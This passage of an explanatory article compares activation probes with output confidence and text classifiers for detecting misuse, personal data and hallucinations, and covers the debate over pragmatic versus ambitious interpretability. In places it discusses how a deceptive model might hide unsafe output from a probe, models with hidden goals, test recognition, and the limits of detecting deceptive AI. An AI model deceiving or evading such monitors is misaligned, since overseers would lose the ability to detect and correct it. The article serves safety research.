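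A simpler change worked better with few examples. Tillman and Mossing added a question after the passage, such as whether it contained violence, and trained the probe on the activation at the end of the prompt. This matched or improved on the ordinary last-token probe in all four tests of generalisation. However, the model has to process the passage again with the question attached, which uses up much of the computation a probe normally saves. The researchers also warn that a deceptive model might treat the question as a cue to hide its own unsafe output, a cue it wouldn't get from a probe that only uses existing activations.

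Neither method clearly beat a specialised text classifier. Tillman and Mossing informally observed that a much smaller moderation model matched or slightly exceeded their best detectors for harassment and violence. That model had a different and larger training set, so the comparison doesn't show which method learns more from the same data, but it shows why a company with plenty of labelled examples might not need to use activations.

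OpenAI's disclosures about its safeguards are consistent with this. In their paper on Anthropic's probe-based system, Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's approach as a topic classifier followed by a check that uses more compute. This is a cascade like Anthropic's, but they don't mention a probe. OpenAI also says it monitors its models' written reasoning. It may use probes it hasn't disclosed.

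### Detecting personal data at Rakuten

At least one company has reported deploying a detector built on features. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a system for the Japanese technology company Rakuten that finds names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so that this personal data can be filtered out before further processing. Goodfire helped to build the detector, so the results come from interested parties.

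The detector runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a separate model from the one that answers the customer. An autoencoder turns Llama's activations into features, and a classifier labels every token. Adding another probe to this model takes very little compute, but the first one requires running the whole 8-billion-parameter model, extra computation that Anthropic's probes avoid.

To protect customers' privacy, Goodfire trained the detectors only on synthetic messages in English and Japanese. On real messages, feature-based probes found more of the personal data than plain or attention probes, and they lost less performance between synthetic and real data. This is the best evidence for features so far, because the comparison includes attention probes, which had reduced the advantage of features elsewhere.

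Goodfire suggests that the result differs from earlier studies because the shift to real data was larger, its autoencoder had fewer features relative to the length of the activations, and the detector labelled individual tokens instead of whole prompts. The feature-based probe had no advantage in an English-only test on synthetic data. The show notes for *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, a podcast with Goodfire staff, also list detecting personal data among the tasks where features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

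Goodfire's most striking comparison uses the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that really are personal data, with recall, the share of personal data that the detector finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The feature-based probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 96%, but the same model scored only 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the personal data. The model's activations therefore contained information that was missing from its written answers. Goodfire also estimates that prompting larger models that performed about as well as the probe cost 10 to 500 times as much.

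However, Goodfire also fine-tuned a text classifier for the task that was considerably smaller than the model the probe used. The classifier matched the feature-based probe at finding the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when finding at least half of the item was enough. Its success is unsurprising, because personal data such as a phone number is plainly visible in the text. Goodfire argues that, with probes, a company can add detectors for other kinds of content without retraining the model or affecting the existing detectors. That would matter more to a company that needs many detectors.

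### When the output is enough

A model's output can include the probability it computed for each token, and low probabilities can indicate that the model is guessing. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested whether probes detect hallucinations (false answers that a model makes up) better than these probabilities do.

They asked seven small models 500 trivia questions and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. For comparison, they calculated a confidence score by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in each answer and adjusting for length. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

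| Model | Parameters | Probe | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117 million | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9 billion | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better in the five larger models, even though the researchers reported each probe's best result across several layers and token positions. The paper's abstract gives a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B, but the detailed results imply 0.101. Either way, a developer looking for wrong answers in these models would have done better to use the confidence scores the models already produce than to train a probe.

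The probes had only about 400 training examples each, which may have limited their performance. Tillman and Mossing used about 8,000 examples from GPT-4o, and their probes detected false answers much better than the model did when asked whether its answer was correct. They didn't compare the probes with the probabilities of the original answers, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

Roy and colleagues argue that probes still have an advantage in timing, because they can flag a likely error before the model has written anything. The evidence for this is weak. Their probes had AUROCs of at most 0.663 at that point, and the signal was significantly stronger there than a few tokens later in only two of the seven models. The model also computes probabilities for the first token of its answer at that point, which would give a rough confidence score just as early, but the study calculated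 confidence only over whole answers.

The result probably doesn't extend to misuse. Output probabilities measure a model's confidence in its next token, which is closely related to whether it can answer a trivia question correctly. They don't directly measure whether a request is dangerous, and a model can write attack code with high confidence.

### The dispute over credit

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to work out the algorithms inside neural networks. After disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, the team changed how it chooses and judges its work. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that a project should aim at a problem important for safety and measure progress on a proxy task, a testable stand-in for that problem. One such task is finding the hidden goal of a model that researchers have deliberately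 altered. The team recommends starting with simple methods, including prompting and probing, and developing new ones only when those fail.

Google DeepMind gives two main reasons. Attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks have made less progress than the team hoped, and most existing techniques struggle with large models and long agent tasks. In his 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cited Anthropic's work on test recognition in a Claude Sonnet model, where adding a simple direction to the activations worked better than complex methods. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarises the change in Nanda's expectations as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

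By this standard, even a simple deployed probe is a success for interpretability. The researchers' careers support this claim. János Kramár, who helped write Google DeepMind's negative results on autoencoders, and Joshua Engels, who co-led the study of 113 datasets, are listed first and second on the paper about the probes that informed Gemini's safeguards. Researchers also needed strong plain probes to test autoencoders fairly. Kantamneni and colleagues built an attention probe for this comparison, and it has the same form as the one McKenzie and colleagues used for high-stakes conversations.

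The method's history is another reason to credit ordinary machine learning rather than interpretability. Alain and Bengio described linear probes in 2016, but the logistic regression inside them is much older. Collecting labelled examples, pooling scores, choosing thresholds and building cascades are familiar tasks in machine learning and computer security. An engineer could build Anthropic's probe without knowing what any layer of the model does. However, Alain and Bengio developed probes to understand networks, so probes were an interpretability tool long before companies used them to detect misuse.

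*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field's practical record more broadly. It says that a 2013 method for studying image networks led to a record-setting classifier, and that the discovery of induction heads (parts of a language model that continue patterns from earlier in the text) led to better designs for other kinds of model. These examples are good evidence that interpretability has improved AI systems, but they don't show that a misuse probe depends on understanding the model.

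Others think the field should keep aiming for that understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* associates Leo Gao with this ambitious position, which seeks to explain a whole network from its parts, and argues that both the ambitious and pragmatic camps are missing something. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* gives the main reason to seek a complete explanation. Such an explanation might support guarantees, such as certainty that a model is honestly reporting its beliefs, whereas pragmatic work may only somewhat improve existing safety methods. This argument is strongest for deception, because probes for it depend on labelled examples that researchers can't confidently provide.

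*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how pragmatic projects measure success. If researchers keep whichever method gets the best score, they may discard work that explains more but doesn't yet beat a simple alternative. The benefits of understanding a network may also be impossible to specify in advance, so no proxy task would capture them.

In a companion post, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind replies that research can have a large effect without near-complete understanding. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* argues that guarantees are unlikely to be realistic, because errors in the best current tools would prevent very confident conclusions even if models could not hide their thoughts. It recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. The autoencoder results support this caution, since a method meant to reveal a model's concepts lost information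 that a plain probe could use. They don't show that every future method will have the same fault.

Misuse probes arguably serve commercial release more than alignment, the effort to make models pursue the goals people intend. A misuse filter can stop a customer from getting help with a weapon, but it doesn't make the model honest. Anthropic accepted many false alarms so that it could release Claude Fable 5 sooner, which fits this view, and none of the published studies of deception probes reports using them on live traffic. Still, preventing people from making biological weapons is itself a safety goal. The systems that companies have built to score activations during live conversations could also run a deception probe, if researchers develop one that reliably detects lies the model tells without being instructed to.
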